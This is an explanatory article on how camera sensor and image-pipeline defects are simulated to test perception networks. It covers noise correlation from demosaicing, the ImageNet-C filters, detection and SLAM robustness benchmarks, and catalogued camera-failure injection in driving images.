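# Simulating camera sensor and image-pipeline defects for perception testing

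## How a camera forms an image and where defects enter

Cars, drones and robots use neural networks to find people, vehicles and obstacles in camera images. Engineers train these networks on labelled pictures, most of them sharp and well exposed. Cameras in service also produce pictures that are noisy, overexposed, blurred, skewed, colour-fringed or marked by dirt, and a network that does well on clean pictures can fail on them. Real examples are slow to collect, and people have to label them by hand. Testers therefore start from a clean picture or a virtual scene and compute what a camera with a given defect would have recorded.

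Such a test is useful only if the computed image causes the same errors in the network as a real camera's image would. This depends largely on how accurately the simulation reproduces the camera. A camera forms an image in a series of steps, each working on the output of the one before, so later steps change a defect that enters early.

### From light to numbers

Light first passes through the lens, which spreads the light from each point in the scene into a small patch on the sensor instead of focusing it to a single point. This patch, the point spread function (PSF), grows when the object is out of focus and usually changes shape towards the corners. Glass also bends different wavelengths by different amounts, so the red, green and blue images land in slightly different places or at slightly different sizes. This chromatic aberration leaves coloured fringes along edges between dark and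 light. Wide-angle lenses make straight lines look curved, and less light reaches the edge of the sensor than the centre. Soiling (mud, dust or water on the outer surface) blocks or scatters some of the light before the lens can focus it.

A grid of photodiodes behind the lens, one per pixel, turns photons into electric charge. A photodiode cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers put a red, green or blue filter over each one, usually in the Bayer pattern, where two of every four pixels measure green, one red and one blue. Some automotive cameras use other layouts, such as red-clear-clear-clear (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022, *Camera simulation for robot simulation*).

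Charge builds up in each pixel during the exposure, and anything that moves in that time is smeared (motion blur). Most sensors then read out their rows one after another, so a passing car appears skewed because it moves between the first row's readout and the last (rolling shutter). Photons also arrive at random, so two pixels under identical light collect slightly different numbers of them (shot noise). Once a photodiode reaches the limit of the charge it can hold, further light adds nothing. The pixel reads as white, and the detail there cannot be recovered (clipping).

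The electronics multiply both the signal and its noise by a gain, which the camera raises in dim light. The readout circuits add further error, called read noise, and a converter rounds the result to a whole number. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a review of phone cameras, gives 1,024 possible values per pixel for a typical phone sensor and 4,096 to 16,384 for a single-lens reflex camera. The resulting file is the RAW image, which holds one number per pixel, roughly proportional to the light that fell there.

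### From numbers to a picture

The image signal processor (ISP) turns the RAW image into a colour picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* describes a typical sequence of steps, but notes that the order varies between designs, many of the algorithms are proprietary, and two manufacturers can tune the same ISP to give different pictures.

A sensor in total darkness still outputs a small positive value, the black level, which the ISP subtracts. Subtracting too much sets dark detail to zero, and subtracting too little turns shadows grey. At about the same stage, the ISP fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the frame, which the lens darkens. This also amplifies the noise there.

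Each pixel has measured only one colour, so the ISP next estimates the other two from nearby pixels, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are therefore interpolated, which softens edges a little and can make colours bleed across them. White balance then divides each colour channel by an estimate of the colour of the light. A wrong estimate tints the whole frame. Elmquist and colleagues noticed that the camera on their small test vehicle delivered images without proper white balance, because the function was either off or working badly. A further colour correction maps the sensor's red, green and blue values onto a standard colour space.

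Denoising smooths away random variation, but too strong a setting also removes fine texture. Some ISPs denoise before the colour steps, some after, and some do both. The tone curve maps the sensor's thousands of levels to the 256 of an 8-bit image. It gives more of those levels to dark areas, where people notice differences more easily, so bright areas lose gradation. Finally, JPEG compression discards fine detail and can leave blocky artefacts.

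Only some of these steps can be undone, which is important for simulation. In the test pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), tone mapping and colour correction are invertible, and most of the distortion comes from denoising and demosaicing.

### Why the order matters

The effect of processing order is clearest with noise. In a RAW image, noise is almost independent from one pixel to the next. Demosaicing makes it correlated, because it computes each missing colour from neighbouring measurements and so spreads part of each pixel's error to the pixels around it.

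Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?*, measured how demosaicing correlates noise between neighbouring pixels. They added independent noise to simulated RAW images, ran several demosaicing algorithms and computed the correlation between errors in adjacent pixels (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical). The correlation was close to 0 before demosaicing and between 0.09 and 0.43 afterwards, depending on the algorithm and the colour channel. The algorithm with the lowest correlation between neighbours had the highest correlation between colour channels, 0.84 to 0.90, so its noise looked like grey speckle, whereas independent noise would be multicoloured.

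A noise correlation of 0.4 changes what a detector receives, because detectors shrink images as they process them, and shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. Averaging blocks of two by two pixels cuts independent noise to 50 per cent of its strength. With the correlations that Guo and colleagues found in the red channel for the Hamilton–Adams algorithm, the same averaging leaves about 73 per cent (calculated from their figures). A tester who adds independent noise to a finished image at the same per-pixel strength therefore gives the detector an easier problem than the camera would. Making the added noise stronger to compensate gives it a grain that doesn't match the camera's.

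In real cameras, noise also becomes more correlated between colour channels as the image is processed. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) averaged 20 photographs of a static scene, taken at an extreme sensitivity setting, and treated the average as noise-free. The correlation between noise in different colour channels was about 0.002 in the RAW files, 0.09 in a PNG version and 0.5 in the JPEG. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) concludes that independent noise is good enough for RAW images but inadequate for finished ones.

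Later processing steps also change the noise. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) traces it through a Canon camera's pipeline. White balance amplifies the noise, after the gamma part of the tone curve it no longer reliably increases with brightness, and JPEG compression reduces it. Adding noise of a single strength to the finished image does not reproduce these effects.

Blurring a finished picture can make bright lights too dim. Suppose a headlamp is ten times brighter than the sensor can record, and motion spreads its light evenly over five pixels. Each pixel still receives twice the maximum, so a real camera records a solid white streak. In the finished picture, the lamp has already been clipped to the maximum, so blurring it over five pixels produces a streak at only a fifth of full brightness. For this reason, *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026)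 restores the excess brightness and applies the blur while pixel values are still proportional to light, then goes back to RAW to add noise before running the ISP.

### Three ways to simulate a defect

The easiest method, called synthetic corruption, is to filter a finished image, for example by blurring an ordinary 8-bit picture, brightening it or adding random numbers to it. Any public dataset will do, and the existing labels still apply as long as the filter does not move objects. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) went about as far as this method allows. It applied effects to rendered street scenes in the order they occur in a real camera (lens effects, exposure, noise, colour shift) and even sampled the noise according to a Bayer grid, but its input was still a finished picture.

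Filters also obscure the cause of a defect. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts defects both by the stage that produces them and by how they look, with blur as its standard example. Defocus, motion and heavy ISP smoothing can look alike, but defocus varies with distance, motion blur varies with movement, and ISP smoothing is often uniform over the frame. A detector that performs well on a benchmark's "Gaussian blur" may still fail on the other kinds.

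Partial inversion starts from the same finished picture and works backwards to something resembling a RAW image. *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising* (Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2018) undoes the tone curve and colour correction, divides out the white balance and overall brightness gain, and discards two of the three colours at each pixel. It then adds shot and read noise. The tester can run the ISP steps forwards again, so that the noise goes through demosaicing as it would in a camera. Current work on low-light detection still uses this approach. For example, *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) darkens drone photographs this way.

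Reconstructing RAW data from a finished photograph involves some guesswork. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows which gains the camera applied to a given photograph, so Brooks and colleagues draw them at random from plausible ranges. Undoing the gains also darkens the image and leaves none of the clipped highlights found in real RAW images, so the method needs a special rule to keep white areas white. That rule cannot recover the detail lost to clipping. Local tone mapping, which adjusts different parts of a picture differently, is also hard to reverse. Even so, a denoising network trained on these images had 14 to 38 per cent lower error on real noisy photographs than the previous best method. This is good evidence that the simulated RAW data are realistic enough to train a denoiser, but the experiment did not test whether a detector fails on the same images.

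Physics-based camera simulation begins with the light in the scene. NVIDIA, in an undated post about its DRIVE Sim driving simulator, describes four models: the light in the world, the lens, the image sensor and the ISP. Clipping, blur and noise are added at the same stages as in a real camera, so the simulation doesn't have to reverse any processing first. It does need a virtual scene with realistic materials and lighting, and a good description of one particular camera, including an ISP that its maker may keep secret. The virtual scene may also differ from real images in ways that affect the detector, a problem that the other two methods avoid when they start from real photographs.

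Starting from a 3D scene does not guarantee a full simulation. The renderer that Elmquist and colleagues used produced ordinary colour images without physical light levels, so they could not apply a proper sensor-noise model and added plain random noise to the images instead.

### Scoring a detector and grading a simulation

The usual score for an object detector is mean average precision (mAP). A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled object's box enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. To compute the score for one class, the tester sorts that class's boxes from highest to lowest confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of labelled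 objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all classes, from 0 to 1.

The required overlap strongly affects the score. Carlson and colleagues accept a box at an IoU of 0.5, while Becker and colleagues report mAP@0.5:0.95, the average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter. Authors may also report drops in absolute or relative terms, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 can appear as a drop of 0.10 or of 20 per cent.

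For networks that label every pixel, the score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). If 100 pixels belong to cars and the network marks 120 as car, 80 of them correctly, the IoU for cars is 80 / (100 + 120 − 80), or 0.57. The mIoU is the mean of the IoUs for all classes.

A tester can use these scores to check how well a simulation agrees with reality, at three levels of strictness. The weakest is that the simulation ranks detectors in the same order as real bad images do. A stricter one is that a detector's score falls by the same amount in simulation as in reality. The strictest is that a detector fails on the same objects in both. A buyer choosing between two detectors may need only the ranking to match. An engineer setting a limit on night driving needs the size of the drop to match, and one who wants to fix particular weaknesses needs the detector to fail on the same objects.

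The grades can differ widely, as in this invented example. Two detectors, A and B, each find all 100 pedestrians in a set of clean images. Testers then photograph the same scenes with a real camera in poor light, and separately edit the clean images to simulate poor light.

| Detector | Missed, real | Missed, simulated | Missed in both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
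| B | 50 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The simulation ranks the detectors correctly, since A beats B both times, but the drop is ten pedestrians too small for each. A's overlap of 6 misses is what random guessing would give, since A misses 30 per cent of pedestrians in reality and 30 per cent of its 20 simulated misses is 6. Perhaps the real camera loses people in dark clothing, while the simulated noise, spread evenly over the picture, hides people who are far away. If the tester strengthens the noise until A misses 30 and B misses 50, the size of the drop will be exactly right, but the simulation may still hide the wrong pedestrians. Adjusting the noise strength can therefore match the drop without making the camera model more faithful. The mAP score would not reveal the problem, because it averages over the whole dataset and different sets of misses can give the same value.

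A fair target for a simulation is for its detections to match those in a real image as often as detections in two real captures match each other. Even two photographs taken a moment apart contain different shot noise, so a detector near its limit may find a pedestrian in one and miss the same pedestrian in the other. NVIDIA reasoned in a similar way about camera geometry. It found no accepted standard for how much error a sensor simulation may have, so it used the error of real-world calibration as its limit. For perception, Elmquist and colleagues compare a network's performance on batches of real and simulated images with similar content. This measures how much performance drops, but not whether the network detects the same individual objects.

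## Standard image corruptions and how well they predict real robustness

Synthetic corruption is the easiest way to test a network on bad images, and one set of filters has become the standard. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created these filters to test image classifiers, which give each picture a single label. They applied 15 filters at five severity levels to each validation photograph in ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 categories. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, holds 75 altered versions of each photograph.

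### The ImageNet-C recipe

Three of the filters add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise), four blur the picture (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are grouped as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four as digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Most imitate something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the filters for variety and did not fit any of them to a particular camera, reasoning that a network that improves on many different filters has probably become more robust in general. They also asked researchers not to train on the filters, since earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur does not prepare a network for others.

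A network's score on one filter is the sum of its error rates at the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest filters from dominating the result. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these scores over all 15 filters, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. It made roughly 23 per cent fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images and 45 per cent fewer on clean ones, so only part of the improvement on clean images carried over to corrupted ones.

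Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their benchmark weights all corruption types and severity levels equally. Its mean corruption error (mCE) is therefore useful for comparing two networks, but not for estimating how often either would fail in deployment.

### What the filters compute

All the filters work on finished images, with colour values from 0 to 1. The settings below come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library that includes an adapted copy of the original code, and apply to images at least 65 pixels wide.

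| Filter | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | Photon count at full intensity | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | Share of values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | Disc radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Brightness | Amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

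The Gaussian noise filter adds a separate random number to each colour value, drawn from a bell curve with a given standard deviation, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. At level 3 the standard deviation is 0.18, or about 46 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The noise is equally strong in shadows and highlights. It is also independent from one value to the next, whereas demosaicing leaves real noise correlated between neighbouring pixels.

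The shot noise filter simulates photon counting. It multiplies each value by the count in the table, draws a random whole number from the Poisson distribution (which describes random arrivals) with that mean, and divides by the count again. At level 5 a white pixel represents three photons per colour, so every colour value comes out as 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This calculation would be right for a RAW image, where values are proportional to light. In a finished image they no longer are, so the filter distributes the noise incorrectly. It gives a white pixel about 3.2 times as much noise as a pixel with a value of 0.1, whereas the tone curve in a real pipeline largely removes this link between noise and brightness.

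The impulse noise filter sets a random share of the colour values to either 0 or 1, which scatters coloured dots over the picture.

The defocus blur filter replaces each pixel value with the average over a disc around it. The disc is the same size everywhere, whereas real defocus varies with distance. Lens-kernel benchmarks replace the disc with the blur patterns of optical aberrations. The motion blur filter averages along a short line at a random angle, using the same line for the whole picture. Zoom blur averages the picture with copies of itself enlarged by up to 10 per cent at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 5. Frosted glass blur smooths the picture, swaps pixels with near neighbours and smooths again. All four filters start from clipped values, so they make bright lights too dim.

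The brightness filter converts the picture to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of a pixel's three colour numbers. It adds the amount in the table to the value, cuts the result off at 1 and converts back. Because the amount added is constant, level 3 multiplies a value of 0.2 by 2.5 but a value of 0.6 by only 1.5, whereas a longer exposure would multiply the light at every pixel by the same factor. The filter also preserves each pixel's saturation, while a real sensor clips the colours separately, which bleaches overexposed areas towards white. None of the five levels makes a picture darker.

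### From classifying pictures to finding objects

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the 15 filters to pictures of any size and applied them to three detection datasets. COCO-C uses everyday photographs from COCO, Cityscapes-C uses street scenes filmed from a car, and Pascal-C uses an older general collection. Their main score is the mean mAP over all 75 combinations of filter and level. Dividing it by the clean mAP gives the share of performance the detector keeps.

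The mAP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell by about half on COCO-C (0.363 to 0.182) and by about two-thirds on Cityscapes-C (0.364 to 0.122). Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

They also tested the detector on real night images. After training on daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, Faster R-CNN scored 0.300 by day and 0.215 at night. Adding copies of the training pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which makes a network rely less on surface texture, raised the night score to 0.225 with no loss by day. On Cityscapes-C, the same technique had raised the score from 0.122 to 0.172.

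Scores improved by 41 per cent on the synthetic filters but only 5 per cent on real night driving. The two datasets differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gain on the filters was still a poor predictor of the gain at night.

### What a severity level measures

Averaging over five levels makes sense only if the levels reflect how much the image changes. Becker and colleagues measured that change at each level. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies 59 filters to the 5,000 validation images of COCO. Nineteen of the filters come from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 from a catalogue of camera failures.

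Each altered image was compared with its clean original in three ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel error in decibels, and a higher number means a smaller error. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it equals 20 × log₁₀(1/e), where e is the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical pixel difference between the two images. An error of 0.1 gives 20 dB, and halving the error adds about 6 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images.

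For Gaussian noise, PSNR falls from 22.3 dB at level 1 to 10.6 dB at level 5. Converting these figures back into errors lets us compare them with the noise the filter adds.

| Level | Noise added (standard deviation) | Measured PSNR (dB) | Error implied by the PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 22.3 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 19.0 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 15.8 | 0.162 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 13.1 | 0.221 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 10.6 | 0.294 |

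The error in the picture is always smaller than the noise added, by about 5 per cent at level 1 and 23 per cent at level 5, because clipping stops black pixels from becoming darker and white pixels from becoming brighter. The strength of a level therefore depends on the picture. In an almost entirely black picture, clipping removes about half of the random changes.

The steps between levels shrink in decibels, from 3.3 dB between levels 1 and 2 to 2.5 dB between levels 4 and 5, but grow when measured as error, from 0.036 to 0.073. Neither scale includes light level, gain or exposure time. A tester would have to name a camera and its settings to turn "level 3" into a physical condition, because the same amount of noise could occur at dusk with a small sensor and in near darkness with a large one.

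Level 3 also differs in strength from one filter to the next. It gives 26.7 dB for JPEG compression, 22.2 for defocus, 20.2 for motion blur and 12.9 for brightness. The mean squared error for brightness is 24 times that for JPEG. The filters named "white noise" in the image-quality set reach only 20.5 dB at level 5, between levels 1 and 2 of the ImageNet-C noise. The effect of a single filter can also depend on image size. YAMLE's code for images of 32 pixels or less adds as much Gaussian noise at level 3 as its code for large images adds at level 1. A defocus disc of radius 6 covers about 6 per cent of the width of a 224-pixel image, but less than 1 per cent of a 2,048-pixel Cityscapes frame.

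For some filters, a higher level does not always change the picture more. The saturation filter, one of the extras, alters the picture less at level 3 (22.9 dB) than at level 2 (20.8 dB). This is because, in the code, levels 1 and 2 reduce saturation, while levels 3 and up increase it.

PSNR predicts little about how well detectors perform. Michaelis and colleagues plotted the share of its score that Faster R-CNN kept under each filter against the size of the pixel error. They found a weak positive correlation of 0.45, meaning the detector kept somewhat more of its score under filters that changed the pixels more. Brightening alters every pixel but leaves edges intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels and does great damage. Becker and colleagues therefore present their measurements as a description of the images and do not claim that they predict difficulty.

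Some of those measurements look wrong. For Gaussian noise at level 5, the SSIM difference is only 0.067, where 0 means identical, which is hard to reconcile with a PSNR of 10.6 dB. One version of JPEG compression has a PSNR below 5 dB at its mildest setting. The PSNR figures for Gaussian noise are more trustworthy because they match what the filter's settings and clipping would produce.

### Comparing the filters with real driving images

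Even if the levels have no physical meaning, the filters could still distinguish good networks from bad ones. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that label every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes. They scored each network on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 filters applied, using only level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then scored the same networks on ACDC, a set of real driving pictures taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

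Across the networks, the mean mIoU over all synthetic filters had a linear correlation of 0.759 with the mIoU on real ACDC images. Using each network's score on its worst filter instead of the mean gave a slightly higher correlation.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the filters are a reliable substitute for real conditions for comparing networks. They argue that if networks that do well on the filters also tend to do well on the road, a research group can choose between designs without collecting real pictures. The result supports this use, but a correlation of 0.759 leaves about 42 per cent of the variation in real scores unexplained.

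Some individual filters predicted real robustness less well. The correlation between networks' performance under synthetic brightness and at real night was 0.270, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute this to the filter's failure to model night-time conditions. The filter only brightens images, so the comparison matched each network's tolerance of overly bright pictures with its tolerance of darkness. ImageNet-ES comes closer to the real problem because it uses a real camera to photograph ImageNet pictures under varied light and exposure settings.

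A high correlation also does not determine the size of the drop on real pictures. Three networks, each with a clean mIoU of 0.80, could score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 on the synthetic filters and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 on real pictures. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but the best network would lose a quarter of its clean score on the filters and more than 60 per cent on real pictures.

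Some of the 0.759 may also reflect general quality, since a better network tends to do better on any images. Michaelis and colleagues saw this with detectors on COCO-C. When they gave Faster R-CNN a stronger feature extractor, its corrupted score rose by about as much as its clean score, so the clean scores alone were enough to rank the versions correctly. Correlating clean Cityscapes scores with ACDC scores would show how much the filters add to what clean scores already predict.

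The evidence is even thinner for camera defects. ACDC sorts its images by night, rain, snow and fog, and has no labels for noise, blur or lens defects. The night images probably contain noise and motion blur, but mixed with darkness and glare. Seven of the 15 filters add noise or blur, but the comparison cannot show whether any of them predicts how well a network performs on images with the real defect. The comparison also does not cover object detectors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same university, tested 61 detectors under 25 corruptions, all synthetic.

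### Rankings and failures in visual localisation

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, August 2026) examines whether a synthetic test identifies the right system for a different task, simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which works out a camera's path from its video while building a map of the surroundings. The paper compares three single-camera systems. ORB-SLAM2 tracks hand-designed image features, DPVO uses a neural network to track small patches, and DROID-SLAM uses a neural network to match frames densely and then re-optimises the whole path.

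A study altered one drive from KITTI, a driving dataset, in 115 ways. Sixty-five versions used 13 of the ImageNet-C filters at five severity levels. Another 35 used effects that depend on scene depth or physical structure, such as focus that varies with distance, and 15 combined two effects at a time. The score was the typical distance between the estimated and true positions after aligning the two paths.

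ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path for every clean KITTI drive, but for only 37 of 63 attempts with the simple filters, and it never returned one with Gaussian or impulse noise. The two neural systems returned a path every time, but under the depth-aware and combined effects the path was often off by more than 100 metres. In a vehicle, a lost track can trigger a switch to other sensors, while a wrong path may go to the planning software without warning. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues report whether a system returned a path separately from how accurate the path was. An average error would leave out the runs in which ORB-SLAM2 returned no path.

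The choice of corruption also changed the ranking of the neural systems. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons with the simple filters, but DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 with depth-aware effects and 14 of 15 with combined effects. To see which ranking was right, Thomas and colleagues ran both systems on real recordings from 4Seasons, a dataset of drives in different weather and light. The combined effects gave the same ranking as the real recordings in two bad-weather comparisons, but the opposite ranking for evening light. DROID-SLAM's error was 5.5 metres lower when evening light was simulated by changing brightness and contrast, while DPVO's was 10.9 metres lower on the real evening drive.

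More elaborate simulation did not help in the evening case. The depth-aware low-light effect also favoured DROID-SLAM at every level tested. The plain brightness and contrast filters, applied separately, favoured DPVO, matching the real drive. The match was probably luck, at least for brightness, since a filter that lightens images is a poor model of dusk.

The evening result comes from a single recording, made on a different route and with a different camera from the synthetic test. Even on clean KITTI drives, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another, so the route as well as the light could have contributed to the reversal. Thomas and colleagues recommend using the simple filters for broad, low-effort screening, then depth-aware effects, and then real recordings of the condition in question.

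## Injecting catalogued camera failures into driving images

A tester can simulate camera defects by listing the camera's parts, working out how each can fail, and altering good pictures to match. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) did this for a car's front camera in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, and tested six car detectors on the altered pictures. Unlike the ImageNet-C filters, which start from what a bad picture looks like, this method gives every defect a cause, but the tester still has to decide how severe to make each defect.

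### From a parts list to altered pictures

Ceccarelli and Secci used failure modes and effects analysis, a standard reliability engineering method in which engineers list the ways each component can fail, trace the causes and effects, and rank the failures by both likelihood and harm. They divided the camera into lens, body, Bayer filter, image sensor and ISP. For each failure they noted the part's input and output, and whether the camera delivers an altered picture or none. They found no reliable data on how often the failures happen, so they left out the ranking and used experiments to estimate the harm.

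Their list has 26 failures. They dropped three that leave no image (such as a dead ISP), three with no single typical effect (such as heat damage) and two they considered very rare. They also dropped uncorrected lens distortion, because the KITTI driving images do not come from wide-angle lenses, and merged two failures with others that look the same. The remaining 15 produced 130 altered copies of the test images.

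Four of the detectors use a single camera: FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and a variant built on the ResNet50 network. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, are stereo detectors, which work out distance from the differences between two cameras' images. For these, Ceccarelli and Secci altered only one of the two images. They scored each detector by its average precision (AP) for cars, as a percentage, and a box had to overlap the labelled car by at least 70 per cent to count as correct. On clean images, all six scored between 86 and 90.

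| Failure | Part | How the failure was injected | Settings | AP of the single-camera detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Lens | Average over a square of up to 25 × 25 pixels | 25 | 60 or less at 10 × 10 |
| Brightness | Lens | Scale pixel values by 0 to 15 | 10 | Large losses at both extremes |
| Scratches | Lens | Overlay a picture of scratched glass | 16 | 82 to 87 on average |
| Dirt | Lens | Overlay a picture of dirt | 36 | 84 to 88 on average |
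| Rain | Lens | Overlay a picture of drops | 5 | 67 to 74 on average |
| Dead pixels | Sensor | Set up to 500 pixels, or whole lines, to black | 6 | At most 4 points lost |
| Banding | Sensor | Overlay a picture of dark stripes | 2 | At most 4 points lost |
| Missing noise reduction | ISP | Add Gaussian noise | 10 | Falls steadily |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | ISP | Add colour fringes, with or without blur | 4 | 1 to 56 |

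### Which failures mattered

Chromatic aberration did by far the most consistent damage. At the weaker setting without blur, FastBox's score fell from 87 to 23 and ResNet50's from 88 to 56. At the stronger setting with blur, no single-camera detector scored above 14.

The stereo detectors kept more of their score for boxes drawn on the image, but almost stopped placing cars correctly in three dimensions. DSGN's three-dimensional AP fell from 71 to about 1, and Disp R-CNN's from 58 to about 2, probably because only one camera had fringes, which disturbs the comparison a stereo detector uses to calculate distance. Disp R-CNN's AP rises to 9.09 at the stronger setting, but this apparent recovery is probably a product of the scoring. An older way of calculating AP, based on 11 recall levels, gives one eleventh of 100, or 9.09 when rounded, to a detector that is right only about its most confident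 boxes.

Dead pixels and banding had little effect. The worst result in either group was ResNet50's drop from 88 to 84, which happened both with 500 dead pixels and with one of the two stripe patterns. But 500 pixels are only about 0.1 per cent of a KITTI image, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of a badly damaged sensor.

A real dead pixel would also look different from the injected one, which is a single black dot in the finished picture. The ISP normally hides a dead pixel, and if that fails, demosaicing spreads the missing value into a small coloured blot.

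To simulate missing demosaicing, Ceccarelli and Secci split each pixel into its colour components, which doubled the image's height and width. Four detectors then scored zero and DSGN crashed, while Disp R-CNN still scored 89. A real RAW image is no larger than the finished one, so the zeros and the crash may come from the enlarged image rather than from the missing demosaicing.

They simulated a missing Bayer filter by multiplying the red, green and blue values by 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11, the weights for converting colour to grey. The single-camera detectors fell below 10. A greyscale conversion also adds the weighted values together, but the description mentions only the multiplication. That alone would produce a dark, greenish picture, so it is unclear whether the detectors failed because of the missing colour or because the picture was dark and tinted.

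### No detector was best throughout

Ceccarelli and Secci conclude that none of the six detectors was significantly more robust than the others, but they ran no statistical test, and the detectors did behave differently. FastBox, trained on images with random brightness changes, coped slightly better with brightness failures than the other single-camera detectors. Under the mildest chromatic aberration it did worst, scoring 23 against 42 to 56 for the other three. Flare, added as spots of light at random positions, lowered SqueezeDet+'s score from 89 to 57 but lowered the stereo detectors' scores by at most 13 points. The two stereo detectors still had a clean image from the second camera, so their advantage does not show that their networks are more robust.

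Small differences in these scores mean little. Drawing a black vertical line down the middle of one camera's image raised Disp R-CNN's three-dimensional AP from 58 to 63. That defect shouldn't improve detection, so a gap of about five points in three-dimensional AP could be chance.

### Injecting failures while a car is driving

Ceccarelli and Secci ran 17 of the failure settings in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, because a detector's score on single images does not show how a car would drive with the same camera. At every step, they altered the simulated camera's image and passed it to a trained driving network, which chose five points for the car to steer through. They ran each setting 150 times in a small town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Including another 150 runs with unaltered images, they completed 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving.

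The network had four collisions with clean images, five with one dead pixel and six with banding. The worst results came from all-black images, blur, noise, condensation and a scratched lens, even though the network's training had included blurred and noisy images. On KITTI, by contrast, the detectors tolerated most scratches. The simulator test applied only one scratch picture, to much smaller images (384 by 160 pixels), so it is unclear whether the driving task, the image size or that particular scratch made the difference.

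With some camera failures, the car braked for another vehicle and stayed stopped until the run timed out. These runs ended without a collision, so ranking the failures by collisions gave a different order from ranking them by completed trips. Even with all-black images, the car finished some trips on straight roads because it kept driving and nothing was in the way.

### A larger catalogue with severity levels

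The catalogue that supplied COCO-Degradation's 16 camera failures adds five severity levels and many more detectors. Five failures are camera damage, including a broken focus motor and noisy CCD and CMOS sensors. Eight are damage to the image signal processor (ISP), covering nearly every processing step: black level (too much or too little subtracted), lens shading, white balance, bad-pixel correction, demosaicing, gamma and colour conversion. Three are board-level damage, with faults in timing, memory or the image cable.

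Its compilers applied these failures to COCO and BDD100K and tested twelve detectors. Failures that change colours did the most harm. Detectors that scored well on clean images were still vulnerable, and existing methods for improving robustness helped only a little. Detectors built on transformers (networks that relate all parts of an image to one another) missed fewer objects than other designs. Ceccarelli and Secci did not see this pattern, but they tested no transformer-based detectors.

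The finding about colour depends on how strong each failure was. Judging by the measurements of Becker and colleagues, the levels are no more comparable across failures here than in ImageNet-C. At level 3, wrong colour conversion gives a PSNR of 11.6 dB and wrong white balance gives 28.9 dB, so the pixel error from wrong colour conversion is about seven times as large. A detector that fails on wrong colour conversion may be reacting to the size of the change rather than to the colour.

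The levels are also uneven within a single failure:

| Failure | PSNR at level 1 (dB) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma fault | 14.5 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| White balance fault | 29.9 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| Lens obstruction | 15.9 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
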